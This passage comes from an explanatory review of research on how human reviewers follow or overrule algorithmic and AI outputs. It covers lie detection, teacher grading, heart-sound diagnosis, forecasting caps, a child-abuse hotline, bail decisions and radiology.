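|---|---|---|---|
| Judged first | 32 of 74 (43%) | 32 (43%) | 10 (14%) |
| Saw the AI first | 26 of 76 (34%) | 35 (46%) | 15 (20%) |

The difference in accuracy between the groups could be due to chance. In the group that judged first, 49 people were correct before they saw the AI's rating and 32 were correct afterwards.

Few people fully accepted the AI's wrong rating. Far more chose "medium", which lay between the witness testimony and the AI's rating. Agudo and colleagues conclude that there was little excessive compliance, which is true if compliance means full acceptance, but reviewers who moved only partway toward the AI's rating still gave the wrong answer. Some of the "medium" ratings probably reflect ordinary doubt, since a third of the people who had not yet seen the AI's rating also failed to give the correct answer.

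The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements. The AI was wrong in three of the cases. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who had not seen the AI's wrong rating gave an average of 18, and those who had seen it gave 28. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. If participants took the AI's "high" to mean 100 and its "low" to mean 0, these shifts correspond to giving its rating a weight of a little over 0.1.

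Again, judging the cases before seeing the AI's ratings did not keep wrong ratings from influencing final decisions. After seeing the ratings, 31% of those who judged first got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30% of those who saw the ratings first. About a fifth of the first group and a quarter of the second accepted at least one wrong rating outright.

In other experiments, people did better when they answered before seeing the algorithm's output. Agudo and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which people estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Those who made their own estimate first, then revised it after seeing the algorithm's, were the most accurate. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues, people identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answer were less likely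 to follow it when it was wrong.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave 48 physicians an AI that classified heart sounds, then made the AI less and less reliable as the trial went on. The physicians' performance declined along with the AI's, even among those who had to classify each sound before seeing its answer. The physicians' performance declined even at stages where they were more accurate than the AI.

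*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the trial, reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58% as the AI's reliability fell in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last stage, the physicians who had judged first were right 52% of the time and the others 65%. With so few physicians, a gap of that size may not mean that judging first did any harm.

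Human review lowered accuracy while the AI worked and raised it when the AI failed. At the start, the physicians were about 9 points less accurate than the AI alone. At the end, every one of the AI's answers was wrong, so the physicians reached 58% accuracy only by overruling it. The sounds and the images on the screen also deliberately contradicted each other at that stage, which may by itself have caused some of the physicians' errors in the other 42% of cases.

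According to Neely, only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked. Schlicker and colleagues found that the physicians' confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI. The physicians may have blamed themselves or the difficulty of the task before they suspected the AI.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's output at least leaves a record of what they thought without it. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI only as a second opinion and having a third party decide the cases where it and the reviewer disagree. If the AI contradicted a correct first judgement, their design would record the disagreement instead of keeping only the final answer.

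### Wrong grades from a machine or a colleague

People might follow a suggestion to the same extent no matter who made it. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos tested this with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece and published the study in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. Dolan (2026) describes it in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Each teacher saw a piece of student work, a checklist of which parts were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong, since some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and others saw work that deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that the grade came from an AI and others that it came from a human colleague.

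The outcome was the gap between the teacher's final grade and the correct one. When the suggestion was too harsh, this gap was 22% larger for teachers who thought the suggestion came from an AI. Where teachers thought the suggestion came from made no significant difference when it was too lenient.

The size of the effect depends on how well teachers corrected their colleagues. If a colleague suggested a 5 for work that deserved an 8, and teachers gave it a 7 on average, a 22% larger gap from the deserved grade would mean an average of about 6.8 when the same suggestion came from an AI. In the averaging model, a teacher who privately reads the work as an 8 and finishes at 7 has given the suggested 5 a weight of one third. The AI label would raise that weight to about 0.41.

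Another press account, Parker's *Humans Monitoring AI* (2026), gives the opposite explanation, that the experts intervened more and tended to compensate when the AI was harsh. But Parker reports the same 22% larger gap, and a teacher who compensated more for a grade of 5 would move closer to 8, which would make the gap smaller unless the teacher went well past 8. Dolan's account is almost certainly the right one. It fits the way the researchers measured the gap, and it quotes Megalokonomou directly as saying that teachers were less likely to correct harsh grades from the AI.

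The teachers rated the AI as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, and most did not want to use it. Yet those who saw a harsh AI grade tended to credit the machine with technical ability, as if strictness were a sign of rigour. The effect was strongest among younger, better educated and more technically confident teachers. Reviewers' stated trust in a machine may therefore be a poor predictor of how far they will follow it.

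The direction also differs from that in lie detection, where people resisted accusations more than acquittals. In grading, harsh grades had more influence when they came from the machine than when they came from a colleague. The two findings are not directly comparable, since a low grade is not an accusation of dishonesty, but they make it unlikely that one rule about harsh and lenient outputs covers every task.

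### Why agreement rates hide both errors

A single reviewer can follow a machine too much in some cases and too little in others. Naive advice weighting automatically produces this pattern, and so does a bias towards one answer. The people who judged statements about weekend plans accepted most of the lies that the classifier had wrongly labelled truthful, and they rejected most of its "deceptive" labels, whether or not those were correct.

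Averages can make such a reviewer look well balanced. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 cases correctly, and three reviewers each accept 80 of its labels and reverse 20.

| | Correct labels rejected | Wrong labels accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 100% |
| Random reviewer | 16 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68% |
| Worst reviewer | 20 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 60% |

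All three have an agreement rate of 80%, the same as the machine's accuracy. The first column of figures measures under-reliance and is another form of the break rate. The second measures over-reliance and equals 100% minus the fix rate. An organisation needs both figures, and it cannot work out either from the agreement rate without knowing which labels were right.

High agreement can be equally uninformative. Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, a system that assesses whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there disagree with it in only 3.2% of cases, although just 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. How many wrong ratings the officials accepted cannot be determined from these figures, because the 3.2% covers all prisoners, and most of those classed as low risk may well be classed correctly. Officials may still be relying far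 too much on the system's ratings for the high-risk group.

The average weight on advice has the same weakness. The pathologists' average reliance on the AI was 0.51 by the measure that ignores direction. This could mean that they all moved halfway towards every estimate, or that they adopted half of the estimates completely and ignored the rest, which would be good practice if they chose the right ones.

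Changes to the review process can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Collins notes that in the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, every arrangement that made people less likely to follow a wrong prediction also made them less likely to follow a right one. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Testing only the machine's wrong predictions would have made those arrangements look successful.

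Neely recommends planting known errors among the cases and measuring how often reviewers catch them, which would reveal over-reliance directly. To reveal under-reliance as well, the organisation would need to include cases where it knows the machine is right. It would also need a fair number of each. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors might have a true fix rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%, while catching 50 of 100 would narrow the range to 40–60%. The planted errors must also resemble the machine's real ones, because reviewers who catch obvious mistakes may still miss plausible ones.

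## Limits on how far or how often reviewers may change the output

An organisation can limit what reviewers may change instead of trying to improve their judgement. This protects correct outputs while leaving reviewers some control. Much of the evidence comes from the maths-test experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, published in *Management Science* in 2018, and from later studies that adapted their method.

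### A little control raises uptake

In Study 1, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted the percentile ranks of 20 students from nine facts about each, such as the student's favourite subject and how many of their friends were not going to college. Participants knew that the model used the same facts and that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They could earn up to $5 for accurate forecasts. Three groups had to make a single choice between their own forecasts and the model's for all 20 students. A fourth group saw all the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked.

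| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model | Average change by those who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 0 |
| Move each one by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 4.7 percentiles |
| Replace 10 of the 20 | 73% | 5.3 percentiles |
| Use them freely | No choice offered | 8.2 percentiles |

People who could not change the model's forecasts made larger errors than any other group, because two thirds of them had refused the model.

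Study 2 recruited 816 people online to test how small the cap could be. When people could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. That rose to 71%, 71% and 68% with caps of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles, and the differences between the three caps could easily be due to chance. People changed the forecasts by less than the caps allowed, with averages of 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles. Those with a cap of 5 could have matched the 5.0 average of those with a cap of 10, but they moved the forecasts only about half as far, so people may take the cap as a hint about how much change is normal.

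Reviewers who can move a forecast by at most 2 percentiles can barely affect its accuracy. If a model is off by 17.5 percentiles on average, the average error after their changes must stay between 15.5 and 19.5. People with this limit did better than people who could not change the model's forecasts, but only because more of them used the model.

People seem to want control over human forecasts as well as algorithmic ones. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants the model's forecasts and others another person's. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised uptake from 21% to 41% for the person's forecasts and from 46% to 69% for the model's.

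*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explaining how a model works makes it unnecessary to let people adjust its predictions. In the study, 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. The model added up a separate effect for each input, such as temperature, and half of the participants saw graphs of these effects. Of the people who had to choose between the model and their own predictions, 64% of those who saw the graphs chose the model, compared with 60% of those who did not. Letting people move each prediction by up to 50 bicycles had a much larger effect, raising uptake from 51% to 74%. The graphs did not noticeably change the effect of allowing adjustments.

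Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1,300 participants to test reliably for an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed for the graphs, so their result does not rule out a small benefit. Participants also saw the graphs only once, before they made any predictions, and the researchers did not check whether participants had studied them.

### Limiting the amount or the number of changes

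In Study 1, a cap on the size of changes and a limit on their number worked about equally well. Their results differed in an experiment that Dietvorst and colleagues reported as Study 2 of an earlier working paper. The published article omits that experiment from the main text and apparently cites it as a replication in the supplement.

The 1,040 participants ranked American states from 1 to 50 by number of airline passengers, and could use a model that was off by 4.3 ranks on average. 47% chose to use the model when they could not change its forecasts, 75% when they could move each forecast by up to 5 ranks, and 77% when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. People who could replace 10 forecasts were no more accurate overall than people who could not change any. People who could move each forecast by up to 5 ranks were more accurate, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

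People with the 5-rank cap moved the forecasts by an average of 1.8 ranks. People who could replace ten of the 20 forecasts moved those ten by an average of 4.2 ranks, counting any they left alone as zero. That averages about 2.1 ranks across all 20, so the two groups made similar amounts of change in total, but the second group made it in fewer cases.

If a change is unrelated to the model's error, it raises the expected squared error by the square of the change, so large changes do disproportionate harm. Moving 20 forecasts by 2 ranks each adds 20 × 2² = 80 to the total, while moving 10 forecasts by 4 ranks each adds 10 × 4² = 160, twice as much error for the same total movement. A cap on the size of each change prevents the most harmful mistakes, which a limit on the number of changes would still allow.

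Part of the poor result came from people who refused the model, not from the changes others made to it. People who refused a model when they could replace ten of its forecasts were off by 9.0 ranks, compared with 7.7 for people who refused a model they could not change. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that those who turned down the more attractive offer may have been more careless forecasters. If they had been off by only 7.7 ranks, the average error of everyone allowed ten replacements would have been about 0.3 ranks lower. But in another of the researchers' experiments, people who could replace ten forecasts again made large changes and did no better than people who could change none.

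### Adjusted forecasts against the model left alone

These experiments show that people who can adjust a model's forecasts do better than people who mostly refuse to use the model, but not whether the adjusted forecasts are better than the model's own.

Study 3 in the published article comes closer to answering this. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned 818 people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. In the first ten forecasts, the unchanged model had the lowest average error. Free adjustment led to significantly higher error, and capped adjustment to slightly higher error, a difference that could be due to chance.

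Participants then saw their results and chose a method for ten more forecasts. Those who chose capped adjustment were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, and those who used the model's forecasts unchanged were off by 18.2, a difference that could again be due to chance. Those who chose free adjustment were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own forecasts by 24.5. Because participants chose their own methods, some of these differences may come from the people rather than the methods. Capped adjustment did not clearly improve on the model in either round.

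People whose adjustments were capped were as satisfied as those who had adjusted freely, and about half of each group chose the same method again. Being able to adjust forecasts may make people more willing to give up control later. In the second round, 30% of people who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts chose to use them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had already used them unchanged. But the second group had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had not seen how large their own errors would be.

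Sele and Chugunova made a more direct comparison using the same maths-test task. The algorithm's recommendation for each student and the other person's differed by no more than 2 percentiles. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while the other could change it without limit and did so 63% of the time. The unchanged recommendations were off by 17.4 percentiles on average and the second group's final predictions by 18.0, a small but statistically significant loss of accuracy. People who could make changes were nevertheless more confident in the predictions they submitted.

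In the bicycle experiment, the model was off by about 80 rentals on average. Participants' average errors were 128 when they could not change the model's predictions, 110 when they could change them by up to 50 bicycles, and 100 when they could use them freely. The last group did well partly because everyone in it was given the model's predictions, while many people in the other groups had rejected the model and never saw what it predicted.

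The averages combine people who used the model with people who refused it. If those who used it unchanged were off by 80, those who refused it must have been off by about 179. If people who refused it in the capped group were equally inaccurate, those who used it and could adjust it within the cap were off by about 85, which is close to the model's error but no better.

Bohlen and colleagues found that 68 participants beat the model, 67 of whom could see its predictions, and infer that people can sometimes correct its weaknesses. At most 165 people could both see the predictions and change them, so at most about 41% of those people beat the model. Small random changes to 20 predictions would beat it nearly half the time, because some would happen to go in the right direction, so the count is weak evidence of skill.

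### When higher uptake pays for worse decisions

Permission to adjust the model is worth having if the gain from extra users outweighs the loss from worse decisions. For forecasts, average error falls if

uptake with adjustment / uptake without > (own error − model error) / (own error − adjusted error).

"Own error" is the error people make without the model. The numerator on the right is each user's gain from the unchanged model, and the denominator is each user's gain from the adjusted one. The condition assumes that people still do better with the adjusted model than alone.

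In the second round of Study 3, people's own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles and the unchanged model's by 18.2, a difference of 6.3. The table uses these figures to show how high uptake of the model must rise before letting people adjust it reduces overall error.

| Loss from adjusting | Starting uptake 32% | Starting uptake 47% | Starting uptake 66% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 percentiles | 35% | 52% | 73% |
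| 1 percentile | 38% | 56% | 78% |
| 2.05 percentiles | 47% | 70% | 98% |
| 3 percentiles | 61% | 90% | Cannot pay |

Sele and Chugunova measured a loss of 0.6, and in Study 3 the gap between people who could adjust freely and the unchanged model was 2.05. These figures are only illustrative, because people who chose to rely on themselves may not have been typical forecasters.

When most people refuse to use a model they cannot change, the higher uptake from allowing limited changes can offset even a considerable loss of accuracy. In Study 1, the cap raised uptake from 32% to 76%, which would offset any loss in the table. In Study 2, uptake rose from 47% to 71% with the 10-percentile cap, enough to offset a loss of about 2 percentiles. If the lie-detection accuracies applied (69% for the machine, 67% for capped review and 50% for unaided judges), uptake would need to rise by only about 12%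 of its starting level to offset the loss from review.

In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the alternative to the algorithm was an equally accurate person, so raising the share of people who used the algorithm from 66% to 73% did not offset the loss of 0.6 percentiles. By the table's figures, the increase would have just about offset that loss if everyone else had relied on their own forecasts.

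The trade-off disappears if the organisation can require everyone to use the model. Uptake is then 100% anyway, so allowing adjustments helps only if it makes the forecasts more accurate. Suppose that 47% of staff would accept a model they couldn't adjust, and that allowing capped adjustments would raise this to 71% but add 0.6 percentiles to each user's error. With the figures above, allowing capped adjustments would reduce average error from 21.5 to 20.5 percentiles, while requiring everyone to use the model unchanged would reduce it to 18.2.

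In Study 3 by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had to use the model unchanged were less satisfied than those who could adjust it. The researchers warn that employees who cannot adjust a model may push for a change of method. Their experiments lasted a single session, so they do not show how often this would happen in a workplace.

### Why a cap fails against large errors

A cap on the size of changes blocks large corrections as well as large mistakes. In Meehl's example, a sociologist knows that a professor with a 90% predicted chance of going to the cinema has broken his leg. With a 10-point cap, the sociologist could lower that chance only to 80%, so the final prediction would still be that the professor will go. With forecasts, the same cap lets a reviewer fully correct an 8-point error but remove only a quarter of a 40-point one.

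Private information is most useful for correcting these large errors. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may not improve accuracy when forecasters know something important that the algorithm doesn't. Their participants had the same nine facts as the model, so the experiments could show the errors a cap prevents, but not the errors it leaves uncorrected when a reviewer knows more than the model.

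Removing the cap does not by itself lead reviewers to correct large errors. Sele and Chugunova looked separately at the worst quarter of recommendations, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these, compared with 64% of the others. Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the worst recommendations and 11.3 for the rest. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to serve as a safeguard against large errors.

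However, the participants had little chance of doing so. A student can score far above or below a forecast for reasons that don't show up in the nine facts, and a reviewer who sees only those facts cannot tell which forecasts are worse than others. The experiment provides little evidence about reviewers who have extra information.

Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011), in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, tested the opposite of a cap. They had 130 business students forecast a product's sales for 41 months. The students saw a statistical forecast that ignored sales promotions, and a message board that announced each coming promotion with the estimated effects of similar ones. In other months the board sometimes carried rumours and managers' hunches.

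The system rejected small adjustments from one group. Earlier field research had found that forecasters often make small changes because they see patterns in random variation, and large changes because they know of a real event. The table shows average percentage errors, measured against demand with the random variation removed.

| | Statistical forecast alone | Free adjustment | Small adjustments banned |
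|---|---|---|---|
| 25 ordinary months | 19.6% | 22.9% | 24.7% |
| 7 months with rumours | 22.4% | 26.3% | 33.5% |
| 9 months with promotions | 30.2% | 22.7% | 28.9% |
| All 41 months | 22.4% | 23.4% | 27.1% |

Forecasters who could adjust freely removed a quarter of the error in promotion months. A 10% cap would have made that reduction hard to achieve. If the statistical forecast was 70 units and underlying demand was 100, the cap would limit the adjusted forecast to 77, which is still 23% too low. But forecasters without a cap also changed forecasts in months when they knew nothing useful, and the error this added more than cancelled the gain.

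The ban on small changes made matters worse because people responded by making larger ones. When the system rejected a change in an ordinary month, people made a larger one 35% of the time, and 93% of these reduced accuracy. In months with rumours, they made a larger one 67% of the time. The ban also discouraged useful changes. In promotion months, people tried to adjust 65% of forecasts with the ban and 76% without it. Measured against actual sales, which include random variation, overall error was almost the same with the ban (25.4%) as without it (25.1%).

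The results suggest it would be better to limit which cases people may change. The figures in the table imply that if people had adjusted freely in promotion months and left every other forecast alone, the overall error would have been about 20.8%, lower than in any of the three columns. This limit works only where the organisation can identify in advance the cases in which reviewers have private information. The organisation may also need to enforce it. Goodwin and colleagues advised a third group to adjust only in promotion months, but when people in this group tried to change a forecast in any other month, they went ahead despite the advice more than three quarters of the time. Their overall error was 23.4%, the same as with no advice.

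When nobody can predict which cases will be exceptional, limiting the number of overrides at least allows a full correction. Pokharel and colleagues work out that the best policy is to use an override only if the gain from the current case is at least as large as the expected gain from keeping the override for later. Suppose a worker has one override and two cases left. Half of all cases offer no gain, and the other half offer an average gain of 10. Keeping the override for the last case has an expected gain of 5, so the worker should use it now only for a gain of at least 5.

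How patient a worker should be depends on how unequal the gains are. If every useful override gains 10, the worker should override at the first opportunity. If nine in ten useful overrides gain 2 and the tenth gains 82, the average is still 10, but the worker should pass up the small gains until the last case. Multiplying all the gains by the same number doesn't change when the worker should override, because the value of waiting grows in proportion.

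Pokharel and colleagues compared this theory with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or scarcer transitional housing. The researchers had to infer the default rule from past assignments. Caseworkers departed from it most often on Mondays and early in the financial year, which would fit the theory if they can make only a limited number of departures and each brings a fairly similar gain. Pokharel and colleagues caution that staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern.

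The theory also assumes that the worker knows how much each override would gain and never makes a case worse. Reviewers in the airline experiment also had a budget. They could replace 10 forecasts, and those who used the model changed 7.4 of them on average. They had no private information that would justify large changes, and a budget cannot stop a reviewer from using overrides on cases that only seem exceptional.

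## Overrides by professionals in child protection, courts, radiology and forecasting

Most of the reviewers described so far were students or members of the public who had no information about a case that the machine lacked. Professionals are trained, work on real cases and often have information that wasn't given to the machine, so they might overrule it more selectively. Some do, such as the staff at an American child-abuse hotline, who recognised many cases in which a computer had displayed the wrong risk score. But in a large study of bail, most judges made worse decisions than the algorithm they were overruling.

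### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect to the hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a worker decides whether to send the report for investigation. Since August 2016, the worker has also seen a risk score from 1 to 20. A program calculates the score from county records to estimate the risk that a child in the family will be placed outside the home or reported again. If the score for placement is 18 or higher, the screen shows a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

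After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) treated this fault as a natural experiment, because deliberately showing hotline staff wrong scores would be unethical. The study compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones for 11,802 reports in which workers were free to decide.

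| Reports | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, recalculated score higher | Almost 60% |
| Other reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" flag displayed | 66% |
| "Mandatory" flag displayed by mistake | 57% |

Workers were best at recognising scores that were too low. Reports that should have been flagged went to investigation about equally often whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Workers reacted much less to scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

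The figures for the flag are less impressive than those for the middling scores. Workers overruled 34% of all displayed flags and 43% of the mistaken ones. If a quarter of the flags were mistaken, workers would have overruled about 31% of the correct ones. They would then have been 1.4 times as likely to overrule a mistaken flag as a correct one (*f* / *b* = 1.4), only slightly better than the ratios of 1.2 and 1.3 among lay people judging hotel reviews, weekend plans and defendants. For most of the overruled flags to have been mistaken, about 40% or more of all flags would have had to be mistaken, which seems unlikely because the displayed scores were usually right or nearly right.

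However, overruling a correct flag was not necessarily an error, because the score measures long-term risk and a worker also has to consider what the caller said, any recent investigation of the family and how many investigators are available. In this study, "wrong" means only that the displayed score differed from the recalculated one.

The closest measure of an outcome is whether the social worker who visited the family opened a case. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. So the extra investigations seem to have gone to families who needed help. But the decision to open a case is also a professional judgement, and it exists only for the reports that hotline staff sent on.

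The recalculated scores are also imperfect, because some of the inputs reflect updates made to the records after the call, for instance when a different adult was identified as the perpetrator. An investigation could lead to such an update, which would make the worker who ordered it look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these updates affected the scores less than the zeros did.

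Unlike most reviewers, the workers could open the same county records and see the correct history. They had also learned to read those records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would do as well. The study is good evidence that experienced people with their own access to the facts can limit the damage from a faulty tool. It does not compare them with a working tool, so it does not show that their overrides would improve on one.

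### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

When hotline staff close a report without an investigation, nobody learns what an investigation would have found. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, in which the decision determines whether the true outcome is observed. It affects most studies of real overrides. In bail cases, for example, researchers cannot observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court if released.

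Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. For each defendant, an algorithm recommended release or detention before trial. Judges overruled about 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | Defendants | Outcome visible? |
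|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 740 | Yes |
| Release | Detain | 100 | No |
| Detain | Release | 85 | Yes |
| Detain | Detain | 75 | No |

The outcome here is misconduct, meaning that a released defendant fails to appear in court or is arrested again. More than half of the overrides put the defendant in jail, where misconduct in this sense is impossible. The court's records therefore can't show how many of these 100 defendants would have committed misconduct if released, and anywhere from none to all of these overrides could have been mistakes.

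Leaving out the detained defendants can make the algorithm look better than it is. If judges detain the riskiest people at each score, those they release are safer than their scores suggest. Angelova and colleagues also assumed the best and then the worst about everyone in detention, and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Angelova and colleagues based their estimate on the way the court assigned cases. Its judges worked rotating shifts, so chance largely determined which judge a defendant faced, and different judges saw similar defendants. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the low-scoring defendants and 8% of those released commit misconduct, while another releases 90% and 9% of those commit misconduct. A straight line through these two points reaches 10% misconduct at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated result of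 releasing every low-scoring defendant, as the algorithm would have done. Angelova and colleagues drew such lines through the results of 62 judges and did the same for different cut-off scores.

They then calculated, for each judge,

effect of overruling = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate.

Holding the release rate fixed separates skill from leniency. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, but prefers to release more of them, has a measured effect of zero. In signal detection terms, a loss of skill is a loss of sensitivity, and a change in leniency is a shift in the criterion.

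The method assumes that the lines are straight and that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in this city does forbid judges to consider other goals.

### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Judges' overrides raised misconduct above the level the algorithm would have achieved with the same number of releases.

| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in misconduct rate | 2.4 points | 1.4 to 3.4 |
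| Judges who did worse than the algorithm | 90% | 78% to 100% |
| Judges who did worse than random release | 69% | 41% to 97% |

The first two results are fairly robust. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent offences, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. In a version of the analysis that relied less on linear assumptions, at least 87% of judges still performed worse than the algorithm.

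The comparison with random release is much less certain, as its wide interval shows. It depends on an estimate that 14.7% of defendants would commit misconduct if the judges released everyone. The judges detained 17% of defendants, and 15.9% of those they released committed misconduct. Taken literally, these figures mean that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so the judges were detaining safer people than they released. But the 14.7% estimate could easily be two percentage points too low, in which case the judges did slightly better than random release.

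About 10% of judges beat the algorithm, but they are hard to identify. Angelova and colleagues compared judges who were very likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the rest, some of whom probably did not beat it either. The better group overruled the algorithm about as often as the worse group, and for similar-looking defendants. Experience, gender, race, party and legal training made no detectable difference to which group a judge was in, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

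In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to a defendant's mental health, drug use and financial resources, none of which the algorithm considers, while the weaker judges attached more importance to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the unrelated case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

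Skill at overruling also seems to last. Judges whose misconduct rate was one point above the algorithm's in the first half of their cases averaged about 0.7 points above it in the second half. But Angelova and colleagues warn that the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise for a court to identify its best judges and give them more freedom. Judges can hardly assess their own skill either, because they never learn which people they wrongly detained, just as a doctor who decides against a biopsy doesn't learn what it would have shown.

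The judges in this city had little chance to gather private information. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and most hearings lasted less than five minutes. Judges who question defendants and hear from lawyers might do better.

Judges also respond to who will take the blame. Albright studied bail judges in Kentucky, who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the predictions of risk had not changed, so the judges were reacting to the recommendation and not to new information. Albright suggests that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a mistake, because the judge could point to it if a released defendant committed a crime.

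*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of pretrial hearings, found that judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. When judges follow or overrule an algorithm for such reasons, their choices provide little evidence of whether it is right.

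### Radiologists and evidence they have already counted

Medicine also has selective labels, because doctors order further tests mainly for patients whose scans look suspicious. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by asking five experienced chest radiologists to assess each of 324 past patients. The researchers counted a disease as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with the panel, and any mistake its members shared would count as the truth.

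The experiment involved 227 other radiologists, who gave a probability for each disease and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. They always saw the chest X-ray, and depending on the condition, they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and never used the clinical history, so radiologists who saw the history had information that the AI lacked.

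The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own would have reached 0.88. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their error by 4%.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI's predicted probability of a disease was close to zero, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. They also did worse with the AI if they had been confident, without it, that the patient did not have the disease.

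To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of evidence:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds).

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the disease is present than when it is absent. If the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own evidence are independent, both should have a weight of 1 under Bayes' rule. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88.

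Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's prediction is nine times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. Bayes' rule raises the chance to 69%, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would reach only 34%.

The AI made some judgements worse because the radiologists treated its opinion as independent evidence, although it came from the X-ray they had already examined. This mistake is called correlation neglect. They also gave the AI too little weight, which wastes information but cannot explain the harm, because a person who adjusts too little still adjusts in the right direction.

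Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, the AI gives one patient a 30% probability of having it, and the radiologist has already estimated 40% because of a shadow on the image. The AI's 30% is above the base rate, so it looks like further evidence of disease, and with the estimated weights the radiologist raises that estimate to about 50%. But if the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds nothing, and because it is lower than the radiologist's own, it may even be a reason to lower the estimate. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists in the experiment made this mistake, on average raising their own probability when correct reasoning would have lowered it.

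The radiologists had these problems despite their professional experience. About 60% had worked with AI tools before, and all had seen 50 practice cases with the AI's output. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI's help, but Agarwal and colleagues cite research on the same data in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy predicted who would improve. Radiologists with a realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

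The AI in this experiment is a research system from 2019. With a more accurate one, a weight of 0.26 would waste more information.

### Forecasters who adjust sales forecasts

The selective-labels problem largely doesn't affect sales forecasts, because actual sales are recorded whether or not anyone changed the forecast. Researchers can compare the program's forecast, the adjusted forecast and the actual sales for every product.

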